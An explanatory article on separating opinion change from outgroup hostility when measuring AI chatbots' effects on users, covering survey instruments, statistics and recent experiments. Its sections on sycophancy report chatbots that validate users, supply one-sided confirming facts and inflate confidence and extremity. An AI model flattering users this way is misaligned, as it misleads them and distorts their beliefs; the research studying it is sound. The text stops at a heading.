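# Opinion Change and Outgroup Hostility as Separate Outcomes in Measuring AI Assistants' Effects on Users

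## Two effects one conversation can have

An AI assistant, or chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is a conversational program built on a large language model, which learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. A political conversation with one can affect a user in two ways that researchers measure separately. Opinion change is a shift in the position a person states on an issue, such as how many immigrants a country should admit. Outgroup hostility is negative feeling or judgment toward people on another side, such as supporters of the opposing party, whatever the person's own position on the issues.

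Ruth, a hypothetical user and a Democrat, spends ten minutes discussing immigration with a chatbot. Beforehand, she rates her agreement with the statement "The United States should admit more immigrants" at 70 on a scale from 0 to 100. She also rates her warmth toward the Republican Party at 30 on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), a question political scientists call a feeling thermometer. Afterwards she rates both again, and her answers fall into one of four patterns.

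| What moved | Agreement with admitting more immigrants | Warmth toward the Republican Party |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70 → 58 | 30 → 20 |
| Only her position | 70 → 58 | 30 → 30 |
| Only her warmth | 70 → 70 | 30 → 42 |
| Neither | 70 → 70 | 30 → 30 |

Both numbers can move without moving in matching directions. Here Ruth has come closer to the view more common among Republicans but likes Republicans less. This could easily happen if the chatbot gave her good figures on overloaded immigration courts and housing shortages, then added that Republican politicians, for electoral gain, had blocked the money to fix them. She could equally have been persuaded and come to like Republicans more, ending at 58 and 42.

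An evaluator who recorded only Ruth's position would see a twelve-point shift but miss the ten points of warmth she lost. The shift itself was probably legitimate if the chatbot's figures were accurate and its argument fair, and there is no correct number for Ruth to end up at. An evaluator who recorded only warmth would miss the shift in position. A chatbot that explained why some Republicans want lower immigration might leave Ruth's position at 70 and raise her warmth to 42. She would still disagree with them but dislike them less, and an evaluator looking for agreement would count that conversation as a failure. Combining both numbers into a single "polarization" score is arguably worse than recording only one, since a smaller distance on the issue and a larger dislike could cancel out and look like no effect.

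An assistant is not always at fault when a user comes to feel less warmly toward a party, since accurate news of the party's misconduct may have that effect on anyone. Hostility is still worth monitoring because of its possible political effects. *Affect, Not Ideology* (Iyengar, Sood and Lelkes, 2012) argues that people who impugn their opponents' motives and character are less likely to accept decisions as legitimate when those opponents govern. Disagreement about policy, such as immigration levels, does not imply this and is a normal part of democracy.

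### The statistical terms

Ruth's before-and-after ratings are not enough to show that the chatbot affected her. She might have read a headline in between, and people seldom give exactly the same rating twice even when nothing has happened. Researchers address this with a randomized experiment. They assign some participants by chance to discuss immigration with the chatbot and others, the control group, to do something unrelated, such as chatting with it about houseplants. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so headlines and random variation in ratings should affect both equally. It does less about demand effects, which are changes in answers that arise because participants guess what the researcher wants, because people who have just discussed immigration can guess this much more easily than the control group can.

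The quantity the researchers want is the average treatment effect:

$$\text{ATE} = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

Here $Y(1)$ is the answer a person would give after the conversation, $Y(0)$ is the answer the same person would give without it, and $E$ is the average over everyone. Nobody can supply both answers, so researchers estimate the effect by subtracting the control group's mean from the chatbot group's mean. To evaluate both outcomes, they do this once for position and once for warmth.

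Suppose 500 people talk with the chatbot about immigration and 500 about houseplants, and mean warmth toward the other party is 34 in the first group and 30 in the second. The estimated effect is 4 points. To judge whether that is large, researchers use Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the answers are). With a standard deviation of 20, *d* is 0.2, which is small by the usual rule of thumb. If answers to the immigration question have a standard deviation of 30, a 4-point effect on that question gives a *d* of only 0.13. A comparison of the two outcomes therefore has to state whether it uses points or *d*.

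A different sample of participants would have given a slightly different estimate. The 95% confidence interval expresses that uncertainty. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. In the invented example, the interval runs from about 1.5 to 6.5 points. An interval's width matters most when the estimate is close to zero. An interval from −1 to 1 is decent evidence that a conversation barely moved anyone, but one from −10 to 10 is also consistent with a large effect in either direction, so an evaluator would be wrong to classify it as "neither moved".

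Averages can also hide individual changes. If half the participants move 10 points toward more immigration and half move 10 points toward less, the average effect on position is zero even though everyone has changed their mind. This is one reason opinion researchers measure spread and extremity as well as the mean. Average effects on position and warmth also don't show whether the same people changed on both.

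Randomizing doesn't help if the question measures the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which an instrument measures what it is meant to measure. Ruth's rating of 30 for the Republican Party might reflect hostility toward Republican voters, a low opinion of the party's leaders, or disagreement with its immigration policy. If it mostly reflects disagreement over immigration, the two columns of the table partly measure the same thing, which casts doubt on the distinction between opinion change and outgroup hostility.

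*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position and discussed it with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1. The researchers told the chatbot to present itself as either a Democrat or a Republican, and to either agree or disagree with the participant. All four groups had a conversation, and the comparison group's chatbot shared the participant's party and opinion. Relative to that group, participants whose chatbot agreed with them but claimed to be from the other party felt 4.27 points warmer toward that party (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 5.76). The researchers found no corresponding change in how extreme the participants' own positions were. This pattern is close to the "only her warmth" row of Ruth's table. In a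 follow-up survey at least four weeks later, the difference in warmth was no longer statistically significant.

### How political scientists came to separate the two

The distinction predates chatbots and came out of a dispute about whether ordinary Americans had polarized. Politicians fairly clearly had, since votes in Congress, party platforms and surveys of activists all pointed to a widening gap between Democrats and Republicans. The evidence about the public was less clear. One camp, the "maximalists", held that ordinary partisans' policy views had become more extreme. Alan Abramowitz and Kyle Saunders, for instance, reported that the average distance between Democrats and Republicans on a liberal-to-conservative scale had nearly doubled between 1972 and 2004, even with activists left out.

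The "minimalists", notably Morris Fiorina and Samuel Abrams, replied that most Americans were still near the centre and that the main change was sorting. If conservative Democrats become Republicans and liberal Republicans become Democrats, the two parties' averages move apart even if no one changes their view on any issue.

Both camps were arguing about positions. Iyengar and colleagues proposed to look instead at whether partisans regarded each other as a disliked outgroup. They borrowed the sociologist Emory Bogardus's idea of social distance, which concerns how close a relationship people will accept with members of another group. They also drew on experiments by the social psychologist Henri Tajfel, which found that people favour their own group even when membership rests on something as trivial as a tendency to overestimate the number of dots in a picture. If groups work this way, people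 can dislike the other party without disagreeing with it about policy.

Their main evidence came from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey series. Partisans' warmth toward their own party had stayed at around 70 for three decades, while warmth toward the other party had fallen by some 15 points since 1988, to just above 30 in 2008, roughly where Ruth starts. For comparison, Republicans in the same surveys gave "people on welfare" an average of 50. According to *The Group Theory of Parties*, the typical rating of the other party fell from 48 in the mid-1970s to near 30 in 2016. Ratings of "liberals" and "conservatives" hardly moved over the period that Iyengar and colleagues examined, so the growing dislike seems to have been directed more at the party labels than at the ideologies.

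They found a similar change in answers about family. In 1960, 5% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats said they would be displeased if a son or daughter married a supporter of the other party. In 2008, 27% of Republicans and 20% of Democrats said they would be at least somewhat upset. The earlier interviews were face to face and the later ones were online, with different wording, and the researchers acknowledge that the real increase may be somewhat smaller. In Britain, answers to the same questions showed a modest rise.

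Iyengar and colleagues found that this dislike was only loosely connected to opinions. They took the gap between each partisan's warmth toward the two parties, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and tested how well policy views predicted it in 1988 and 2004. The gap was 0.12 to 0.20 larger for partisans with the most party-typical views on economic and welfare policy than for those with the least. Being a strong rather than a weak party supporter was associated with a similar or larger difference (0.17 to 0.26), and views on cultural issues such as abortion and gay rights had no detectable relation to the gap. They concluded that the two indicators "tap distinct forms of polarization". Mason (2015) described the result as an electorate that "may agree on many things, but nonetheless cannot get along". Economic views did still predict some of the gap, and according to a footnote, that link grew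 stronger among Republicans between the two surveys. But the link is weak enough that an evaluator who knew Ruth's position on welfare spending could infer little about how she feels toward Republicans.

Political scientists usually trace the term affective polarization to the 2012 article, though the article credits earlier scholars with bringing feeling into the study of polarization. A later review, Iyengar et al. (2019), defined it as partisans' tendency "to view opposing partisans negatively and copartisans positively", and contrasted it with the long tradition of measuring the distance between the parties' policy positions. It is calculated as warmth toward one's own side minus warmth toward the other side. If Ruth gives Democrats 75 and Republicans 30, her score is 45. Kim and colleagues' participants averaged 47.5 before their conversations.

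The affective polarization score is warmth toward one's own party minus warmth toward the other party, so it can fall without anyone becoming less hostile. When Kim and colleagues had participants talk with a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them, the score dropped by 3.12 points relative to the comparison group. Most of the drop came from participants feeling less warmth toward their own party. It would be largely wrong to conclude that this group came to dislike their opponents less, so it is worth reporting warmth toward each party separately.

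### How many people use assistants, and how many for politics

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey from February 2026, found that 49% of US adults used chatbots and about a quarter used them every day. The share using chatbots was 33% in 2024, based on a slightly different question. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced in 2026 that its models had passed one billion active users worldwide, CTV News reported.

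Far fewer people use chatbots for politics, and estimates of how many vary a lot with the question. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of adults told Pew in October 2026 that they were using chatbots for information about the upcoming US midterm elections. The figure was higher when AP-NORC asked about "the government" in a poll of 1,036 adults in summer 2026. In that poll, *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), 11% said they got such information from a chatbot at least daily, and another 11% at least weekly. It was higher again when Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked whether people ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, with only about 56% answering "never". Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), put the range of published estimates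 for election-related use at 8% to 40% of adults.

Estimates of AI use for news also depend on the question asked. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reported that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% never did. When Gallup asked in May how much people *relied* on AI tools for news, only 7% said a great deal or a fair amount, according to Semafor's *Americans aren't using AI for news, poll finds* (2026). The upward trend is probably more trustworthy than any single figure.

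Even the lowest figure, 8% of US adults, is about twenty million people, enough for a small average shift in position or warmth to matter if it occurs in ordinary use. The local news site FingerLakes1.com reported Pew's detailed results in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Of the people using chatbots for election information, 76% had looked for candidates' positions and 71% had checked the accuracy of something they had heard or read. Forty percent, or about 3% of all adults, had asked for suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. These percentages are based on 427 respondents and have a margin of error of plus or minus 5.7 points.

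Much of this is looking things up, which is quite different from Ruth's ten-minute discussion. People also read AI-written text outside chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of all adults, whether or not they use chatbots, read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Survey questions about chatbots may miss that exposure entirely.

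## What counts as a change of opinion

When Ruth's agreement with admitting more immigrants falls from 70 to 58, she moves toward the restrictive side and becomes less extreme, because 58 is nearer the middle of the scale. The same twelve-point drop from 42 to 30 would have made her more extreme. Researchers use words like "persuasion", "attitude change" and "polarization" for at least five quantities, including movement toward one side and change in extremity. One conversation can raise some of these quantities while lowering others.

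### Five quantities and their formulas

Write $x_i$ for person $i$'s position on a scale from 0 to 100, and $\bar{x}$ for the mean position of a group.

The signed shift is how far people move toward the side the chatbot argues for:

$$\text{signed shift} = s\,(\bar{x}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{x}_{\text{control}})$$

Here $s$ is +1 if the chatbot argues for the statement and −1 if it argues against it. Large persuasion experiments, such as those in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), measure effects of this kind. The measure is hard to apply to a chatbot that agrees with whatever the user already thinks, because the side it argues for differs from one user to the next. Researchers can set $s$ separately for each person or measure extremity instead.

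Attitude extremity is the distance between a person's position and the midpoint of the scale:

$$\text{extremity}_i = |x_i - 50|$$

Extremity is the distance between a person's answer and the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 100, so it runs from 0 to 50. Researchers usually average it over everyone in a group. It doesn't depend on which side of the midpoint a person is on, so a user who moves from 60 to 40 has switched sides with no change in extremity.

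The gap is the difference between the mean positions of two groups:

$$\text{gap} = \bar{x}_A - \bar{x}_B$$

The groups might be Democrats and Republicans, or people who leaned toward opposite answers beforehand. Researchers have to assign people to groups before the conversation. If they sorted people by their final answers, anyone who switched sides would count as a member of the other group, and the gap between the groups could look as wide as before.

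Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured the gap between the choices of people who initially leaned toward a higher number and those who leaned toward a lower one. They asked 1,510 US adults which way they were leaning on a series of decisions, many of them economic, such as how much of $3 to send to a stranger. For some of the decisions, participants then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before choosing. The conversations lowered the choices of those leaning higher by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of those leaning lower by 0.103, so the gap narrowed by about 0.22.

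The spread of the whole distribution needs no groups at all. The usual measure is the standard deviation:

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

"Issue polarization" can refer to either the gap or the spread. Both differ from perceived issue polarization, which is a belief about where other people stand. Kim and colleagues measured that belief separately from participants' own positions.

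Certainty is how sure people are of their position. No formula gets it from $x_i$, so researchers have to ask a second question, such as "How certain are you of your view on immigration?" If $c_i$ is the answer, the effect of a conversation is

$$\bar{c}_{\text{chat}} - \bar{c}_{\text{control}}$$

A user can be at 50 and entirely certain, for example if she thinks the current level of immigration is right. Certainty can also rise while positions converge. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more certain that they had made the best choice, by 0.14 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer and 0.12 in the others, even as their choices moved closer together. An evaluator who used certainty to measure polarization would have wrongly concluded that polarization had increased.

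### Four users

Suppose four users have opinion scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80. The table below shows the gap between the lower pair and the upper pair.

| What happens | Positions | Mean | Average extremity | Gap | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 22.4 |
| All move up 10 | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 22.4 |
| All move 10 toward 50 | 30, 50, 50, 70 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 14.1 |
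| All move 10 away from 50 | 10, 30, 70, 90 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 31.6 |
| Each pair closes ranks | 29, 29, 71, 71 | 50 | 21 | 42 | 21.0 |

An evaluator who reports the mean finds a ten-point effect if everyone moves up 10 points, but no effect if everyone moves toward 50 or away from it. An evaluator who reports extremity misses the first change and detects the other two. The table has no column for certainty because any of its rows could occur with any level of certainty.

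Average extremity did not change in the "all move up" row because the users at 20 and 40 moved closer to the middle and the users at 60 and 80 moved away from it by the same amount. If the sample had included only the users at 60 and 80, the same shift would have raised average extremity by 10. Something similar may happen in real persuasion studies. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports that AI-written messages moved support for a policy by about 2 to 4 points on a 0–100 scale, with larger effects among people who already somewhat supported it, according to an exploratory analysis. Moving supporters further toward a policy makes them more extreme, even if the main reported result is a modest shift in the mean.

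In the last row, the gap widens slightly while the overall spread shrinks, because each pair has converged on its own position. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the two measures can also give different results when initial leanings are lopsided. A claim that polarization increased is therefore hard to interpret without the formula used to measure it.

### What the midpoint means

Extremity, the distance from the scale's midpoint, depends on how the question is worded. Ruth puts her agreement with "The United States should admit more immigrants" at 70. If the statement were "The United States should admit twice as many immigrants", she might answer 40. Her view of immigration would be the same, but her extremity would fall from 20 to 10 and she would be on the other side of the midpoint. This makes it risky to compare extremity across issues, for example by saying that someone is more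 extreme about guns than about healthcare.

An answer of 50 might come from someone with a settled middle position, someone torn between two strong considerations, or someone who has never thought about the matter. The answer may also be less firmly held than it looks. In *Depolarizing American voters*, Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020) asked 136 people in New York to rate Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on personality traits. They secretly changed most of the answers to moderate ones, then asked participants to explain them. Participants noticed few of the changes, and 94% accepted the altered answers as their own and gave reasons for them. Participants rated candidates rather than policies, but the finding gives reason to be cautious about treating a move to the midpoint as a considered change of mind.

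The evidence does not always support the midpoint of the scale. The right level of agreement with "Vaccines cause autism" is close to 0. A chatbot that moved a user from 50 to 5 on that statement would help the user, even though it would raise the user's extremity from 0 to 45. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the data editor of the *Financial Times* that AI tends to move people toward mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If that is right, AI would lower extremity on issues where experts are near the middle of the scale and raise it where they are near one end.

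When a task has a correct answer, researchers can check whether a change of opinion made people more accurate. On such tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the chatbot reduced participants' errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so answers improved as the gap narrowed. Most political questions can't be checked this way, and it would be a mistake to score every move toward 50 as an improvement.

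Random error is also a problem, because its effect on extremity depends on where a user starts on the scale. If users answer carelessly the second time, someone who started at 100 can only come down, while someone who started at exactly 50 can only become more extreme. A conversation that only tired people out could therefore change average extremity. Conlon and Schwardmann considered whether noise could explain their result. They found some sign of it in tasks with only two options but little elsewhere, and noise would not have made people more accurate.

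### Regression toward the mean

If each participant discusses the issue on which they hold their most extreme view, some of that extremity is likely to disappear even without the discussion. Researchers may still want to use that issue because participants will probably care about it and there is plenty of extremity to reduce.

A user's settled position might be 70 on each of three issues, while his answers vary by about ten points from day to day. On Monday he answers 60, 70 and 80, and the researcher picks the issue on which he said 80. The best guess for his answer on that issue on Tuesday is 70. If he gives that answer, he will seem to have moderated by ten points even though he hasn't talked to anyone.

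Statisticians call this regression toward the mean. For a single question with the same mean $\mu$ and the same spread on both occasions, the expected second answer, assuming a linear relationship, is

$$E[x_2 \mid x_1] = \mu + r\,(x_1 - \mu)$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two sets of answers. If $\mu$ is 50 and $r$ is 0.8, people who first answer 90 will average 82 the second time. Picking the most extreme of several answers makes matters worse, because it favours the answers in which the error happened to point outward.

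Long-term surveys show that extreme opinions can moderate with no chatbot involved. Klein and Stavrova (2023), in *Respondents with more extreme views show moderation of opinions in multi-year surveys*, followed 16,238 people in the United States and the Netherlands, some for as long as 13 years. People who began with extreme positions changed more than moderates did, and tended to move toward the middle. To limit the effect of regression to the mean, Klein and Stavrova averaged related questions together and, for the Dutch participants, used up to 13 yearly rounds of answers. This reduces random error but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the moderation is probably real, but it happened over years. Regression is a bigger concern in a chatbot experiment because opinions are measured again within minutes.

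A randomized control group accounts for most of the regression to the mean, as long as researchers choose issues the same way for everyone, because answers in both groups should then regress by the same amount. It does not remove the limits of the scale, though. On a scale from 0 to 100, a user at 95 can rise by only 5 points but fall by 95. Among such users, a chatbot equally good at strengthening and weakening views would look much better at weakening them.

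### Experiments with sycophantic chatbots

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with and validate the user. The worry is that it pushes people further in the direction they already lean. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 3,285 participants.

In the first experiment described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers told the chatbot to validate or question the participant's view of gun control, or gave it no special instructions. A control group talked with it about owning dogs and cats. All participants rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5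 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 points and certainty by 4.04, while the disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points relative to the control group. The chatbot with no special instructions produced no significant increase in extremity, though the researchers had predicted one. That chatbot is the closest to what someone would get by opening ChatGPT, so the experiments are better evidence of what a sycophantic assistant could do than of what ordinary ones were doing. Conlon and Schwardmann are also cautious, writing that the standard models had no effect and that the explicitly sycophantic or disagreeable ones "sometimes" shifted attitudes.

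The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini), tested which part of sycophancy matters. Some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, and others only validated or disagreed. The sycophantic chatbots left people more extreme than the disagreeable ones did when both gave facts, but there was no difference when neither did. Validation seems to have made the conversations more enjoyable, while one-sided facts seem to have changed people's positions. Because the experiment compared sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones, some of the difference may come from the disagreeable ones moving people toward the middle.

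One-sided facts can mislead even a careful reasoner, as Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show. Suppose a user has seen some evidence $d_0$, adopts a hypothesis $h^*$ and tells the chatbot about it. The chatbot replies with an example $d_1$ that it picked because it fits $h^*$. The user takes this for independent evidence and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs:

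$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

The example was going to fit whether or not $h^*$ is true, so it tells the user nothing about the world. Further examples of the same kind still make the user more and more confident. Now take many users who saw the same $d_0$ and adopted different hypotheses, each in proportion to its probability. On average, their beliefs stay where they were:

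$$E[\,p(h \mid d_0, d_1)\,] = p(h \mid d_0)$$

The users have become more confident in different beliefs, and as a group they are no closer to the truth. An evaluator who looked only at the group's average belief would miss this change.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who saw random sequences that obeyed the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who talked with GPT-5.1 in its default state. The default chatbot also inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic. This does not necessarily conflict with the null result for the unprompted chatbot in the gun control experiment, because a number puzzle is very different from an issue people have argued about for years, and certainty and extremity are different outcomes.

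A sycophantic chatbot can still bring users' opinions closer together. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised favoured the participant's initial leaning, yet the gap between participants' opinions narrowed. When the researchers prompted the chatbot to be more sycophantic, the figure rose to 77% and the gap barely narrowed. Sycophancy did push toward polarization, but in the ordinary version the remaining considerations, which participants might not have thought of themselves, seem to have more than offset it.

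### An experiment that found only weakening

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a result that seems to conflict with these. In this two-wave experiment, 1,968 people talked with GPT-4, which had instructions to strengthen their stated view on an issue such as housing, immigration or economic policy, to weaken it, or to discuss a non-political topic. The researchers measured people's confidence in their belief. They found that the conversations reduced it for up to 21 days, and found no evidence that the chatbot could increase it.

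*AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, a conference abstract by Sevi and Mekik, seems to describe the same experiment. It reports a drop in confidence of about 4 percentage points and 1,293 participants in both waves. If it is the same experiment, about a third of the original participants did not return, and the evidence that the effect lasted comes from those who did. The abstract also describes the comparison condition differently, saying that the chatbot engaged "neutrally" with participants' views. This matters because a neutral conversation about housing could itself change how sure people are about housing.

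The two sets of results partly agree, since disagreeable chatbots also lowered certainty in Rathje and colleagues' experiments. They differ on whether a chatbot on the user's side can make the user more certain. Rathje and colleagues found an increase of about 4 points, while the GPT-4 experiment found none.

Part of the conflict may be statistical, since opinions could have strengthened by too little to detect. The participants who talked with GPT-4 may also have been so confident in their views at the start that the scale left little room to measure an increase.

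The models may also have differed in the facts they could supply. GPT-4 is older than any of the models that Rathje and colleagues used, and the issues were "evolving" ones, so its facts may have been out of date. If one-sided facts are the main thing that strengthens people's views, a chatbot with few good ones would have trouble strengthening anyone's. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it by running both sets of instructions on the same issues with the same model and recording participants' starting confidence.

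A drop in certainty is good if the belief is false or unsupported and bad if it is well supported. *Artificial Influence?* describes a study of 1,690 Americans who each held at least one false or unsupported belief, so for them a drop is desirable.

### Why none of this measures hostility

Extremity compares a person's position with a fixed number, and certainty records how sure the person is of that position, so neither measures feeling toward people on the other side. The outcomes in the abstract by Rathje and colleagues are participants' positions, their certainty, their opinions of themselves, and their perceptions and enjoyment of the chatbots. Neither that abstract nor the abstract of the GPT-4 experiment mentions a measure of feeling toward political opponents.

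A user can become more extreme by moving toward the other party. If a Democrat's support for admitting more immigrants falls from 40 to 25, her extremity, measured as distance from 50, rises from 10 to 25, but she is now closer to the typical Republican. It would be odd to infer that she dislikes Republicans more. Someone at 50 on every issue might still despise both parties.

Certainty looks more closely related to hostility, because someone surer of being right is presumably surer that the other side is wrong. But thinking people are mistaken is different from thinking they are stupid or malicious. A user could become very sure that rent control reduces housing supply and still regard its supporters as decent people who worry about rents.

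Klein and Stavrova observe that people are so alarmed about polarization partly because they take it to imply worsening attitudes toward outgroups. The two may well be correlated, but findings from Iyengar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues give reason to doubt that one can be a proxy for the other, at least among US partisans.

The best reason to suspect a connection comes from research on personal quarrels. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied people who consulted a chatbot about conflicts with someone else. According to Iyer's summary of the earlier preprint, those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers attributed this partly to the chatbot's replies being less likely to mention the other person or that person's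 point of view. A political conversation could plausibly work the same way if the chatbot supplies arguments for the user's side and never explains why anyone would disagree. But the researchers found that people were less willing to reconcile only because they asked about it separately, and a friend or relative in a quarrel is not a political outgroup.

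## What counts as hostility toward the other side

Extremity and certainty don't measure how users feel about their opponents, so an evaluator has to ask about that directly. Political scientists mostly use four kinds of survey question, and sometimes games or choices with real money. In *What Do We Measure When We Measure Affective Partisanship?*, Druckman and Levendusky (2018) asked 2,224 Americans all four kinds of question and compared the answers. (A journal published the paper in 2019 under a slightly different title.) The table shows the questions that Ruth, the hypothetical Democrat, would answer.

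| Instrument | What Ruth reports | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling thermometer | How warm she feels toward the Republican Party | 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) |
| Trait ratings | How well eight words describe the party: patriotic, intelligent, honest, open-minded, generous, hypocritical, selfish, mean | "Not at all well" to "extremely well" |
| Trust | How often she can trust the party to do what is right for the country | "Almost never" to "almost always" |
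| Social distance | How comfortable she is with Republicans as close friends or neighbours, and how upset she would be if her child married one | "Not at all" to "extremely" |

### What each instrument misses

The feeling thermometer takes seconds to answer, and because older surveys used it, researchers can compare ratings across decades. But a low rating such as 30 could come from contempt, fear or mild irritation. *Appraising Measurements of Affective Polarisation in Multiparty Systems*, which compares several instruments in Belgium and the Netherlands, describes the thermometer as capturing something rather shallow, closer to an evaluation than to an emotion. People also use the scale differently, so two people who feel the same way may give ratings of 30 and 45.

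Trait ratings show more about what the dislike consists of. Ruth might rate Republicans as patriotic but mean. Researchers usually subtract the negative ratings from the positive ones, which loses this detail, and a study of chatbots should keep it. If a chatbot told Ruth about a bribery case, she might have good reason to rate the party as less honest. If she also began to rate it as less intelligent and less generous, that would look more like general hostility toward Republicans.

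The trust question is the hardest to separate from ordinary disagreement. Someone who thinks cutting immigration would be bad for the country can hardly trust a party to do what is right when it promises those cuts, however much she likes its supporters.

Social distance questions are about ordinary people and everyday situations, but most Americans already give friendly answers to them. In Druckman and Levendusky's sample, 80% were somewhat or extremely comfortable with friends or neighbours from the other party, and only 5% would be extremely upset by a marriage across party lines. The answers would therefore have little room to improve if a chatbot reduced hostility. They also partly reflect a distaste for politics. Druckman and Levendusky cite work by Samara Klar, Yanna Krupnikov and John Barry Ryan, who found that people assume the imagined friend will want to talk about politics.

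Money games measure hostility through payments instead of questions. In a dictator game, a participant receives perhaps $10 and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. In a trust game, the researcher triples whatever the participant sends, and the stranger decides how much to send back. If participants know which party the stranger supports, giving less to opponents than to fellow supporters is a sign of hostility. In one of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, people decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The task could measure hostility in this way if people were also told the stranger's party.

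Behavior in economic games can also be ambiguous. People may give more to their own side out of loyalty and treat opponents no worse than anyone else, so the researcher also needs to include a stranger with no stated party for comparison. In a trust game, a participant may send an opponent little because she expects him to keep it, not because she wishes him ill. Still, the games and the surveys seem to measure something in common. *Appraising Measurements* cites a 2022 study by Noam Gidron and colleagues in Israel, which found a strong overlap between warmth toward a party's supporters, social distance and discrimination in economic games.

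A costly choice requires participants to give something up. A researcher could offer Ruth $4 to do a task with a Republican or $3 to do it with a Democrat. If she takes the $3, she has given up a dollar to avoid a Republican, which would be hard to explain as a wish to please the researcher. If she takes the $4, she may still dislike her partner, because the choice only detects hostility strong enough for her to give up a dollar. Whether survey answers predict choices like these is a separate question.

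### Why social distance stands apart

Druckman and Levendusky correlated the four sets of answers about the other party. Warmth correlated with trait ratings at 0.52 and with trust at 0.57, and trait ratings correlated with trust at 0.63, all fairly strong correlations for survey answers. Social distance correlated with the other three at only 0.19 to 0.25 (ignoring the sign, which depends on scoring). People who felt cold toward the other party were only slightly more likely to object to its supporters as friends, neighbours or in-laws.

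To explain this, the researchers drew on the psychologist Gordon Allport, who described prejudice as starting with negative feelings and only then leading people to avoid contact. Feeling thermometers, trait ratings and trust questions would measure the feelings, while social distance questions would measure the avoidance. Ruth could despise the Republican Party and still happily water her Republican neighbour's plants. The 2018 draft concluded that social distance questions are not good general-purpose measures of affective polarization, though the published version's conclusion is milder.

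The separation may be less sharp than these correlations suggest. Participants answered the social distance questions about a week before the others, and answers from the same sitting tend to agree more. In a later survey, both researchers and three colleagues asked all four kinds of question in one sitting and found the answers consistent enough to average into a single index. In Belgium and the Netherlands, dislike of a party and its voters was also closely associated with social distance from those voters.

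The correlations were just as weak among participants who rated the other party's voters, so a mismatch between "the party" and "Republicans" can't explain the weakness. The one-week gap may explain some of it, but probably not all of it.

 

Most people are much friendlier toward the other side on social distance questions than on the feeling thermometer, so evaluators should report the two results separately.

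### The party, its politicians or its voters

People asked to rate "the Republican Party" could be thinking of the president, a senator or a neighbor. To find out which, Druckman and Levendusky randomly assigned participants to rate "the party", its "candidates and elected officials" or its "voters". The table shows average warmth toward the other party in each version.

| What participants rated | Average warmth |
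|---|---|
| The other party's voters | 28.8 |
| The other party's candidates and elected officials | 24.7 |
| The other party | 23.4 |

Ratings of the party and of its politicians did not differ significantly, and both were lower than the rating of its voters. Trait ratings followed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that people asked about a party have its politicians in mind more than its voters. They inferred this from the similar averages and did not ask participants whom they were picturing. On the trust question, the differences were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

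A difference of four or five points is about as large as the 4.27-point increase in warmth that Kim and colleagues obtained with a chatbot, so changing a few words in the question can shift ratings about as much as the conversation does. Keeping the wording the same before and after doesn't fully solve the problem, because the conversation may change whom the words bring to mind. Suppose a chatbot tells Ruth about a Republican roofer who worries about his wages. When she next rates "the Republican Party", she may think of the roofer instead of a senator and answer 35 instead of 30, even though her feelings about roofers and senators haven't changed. Asking about voters and politicians separately would make this easier to detect.

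### The opponent people imagine

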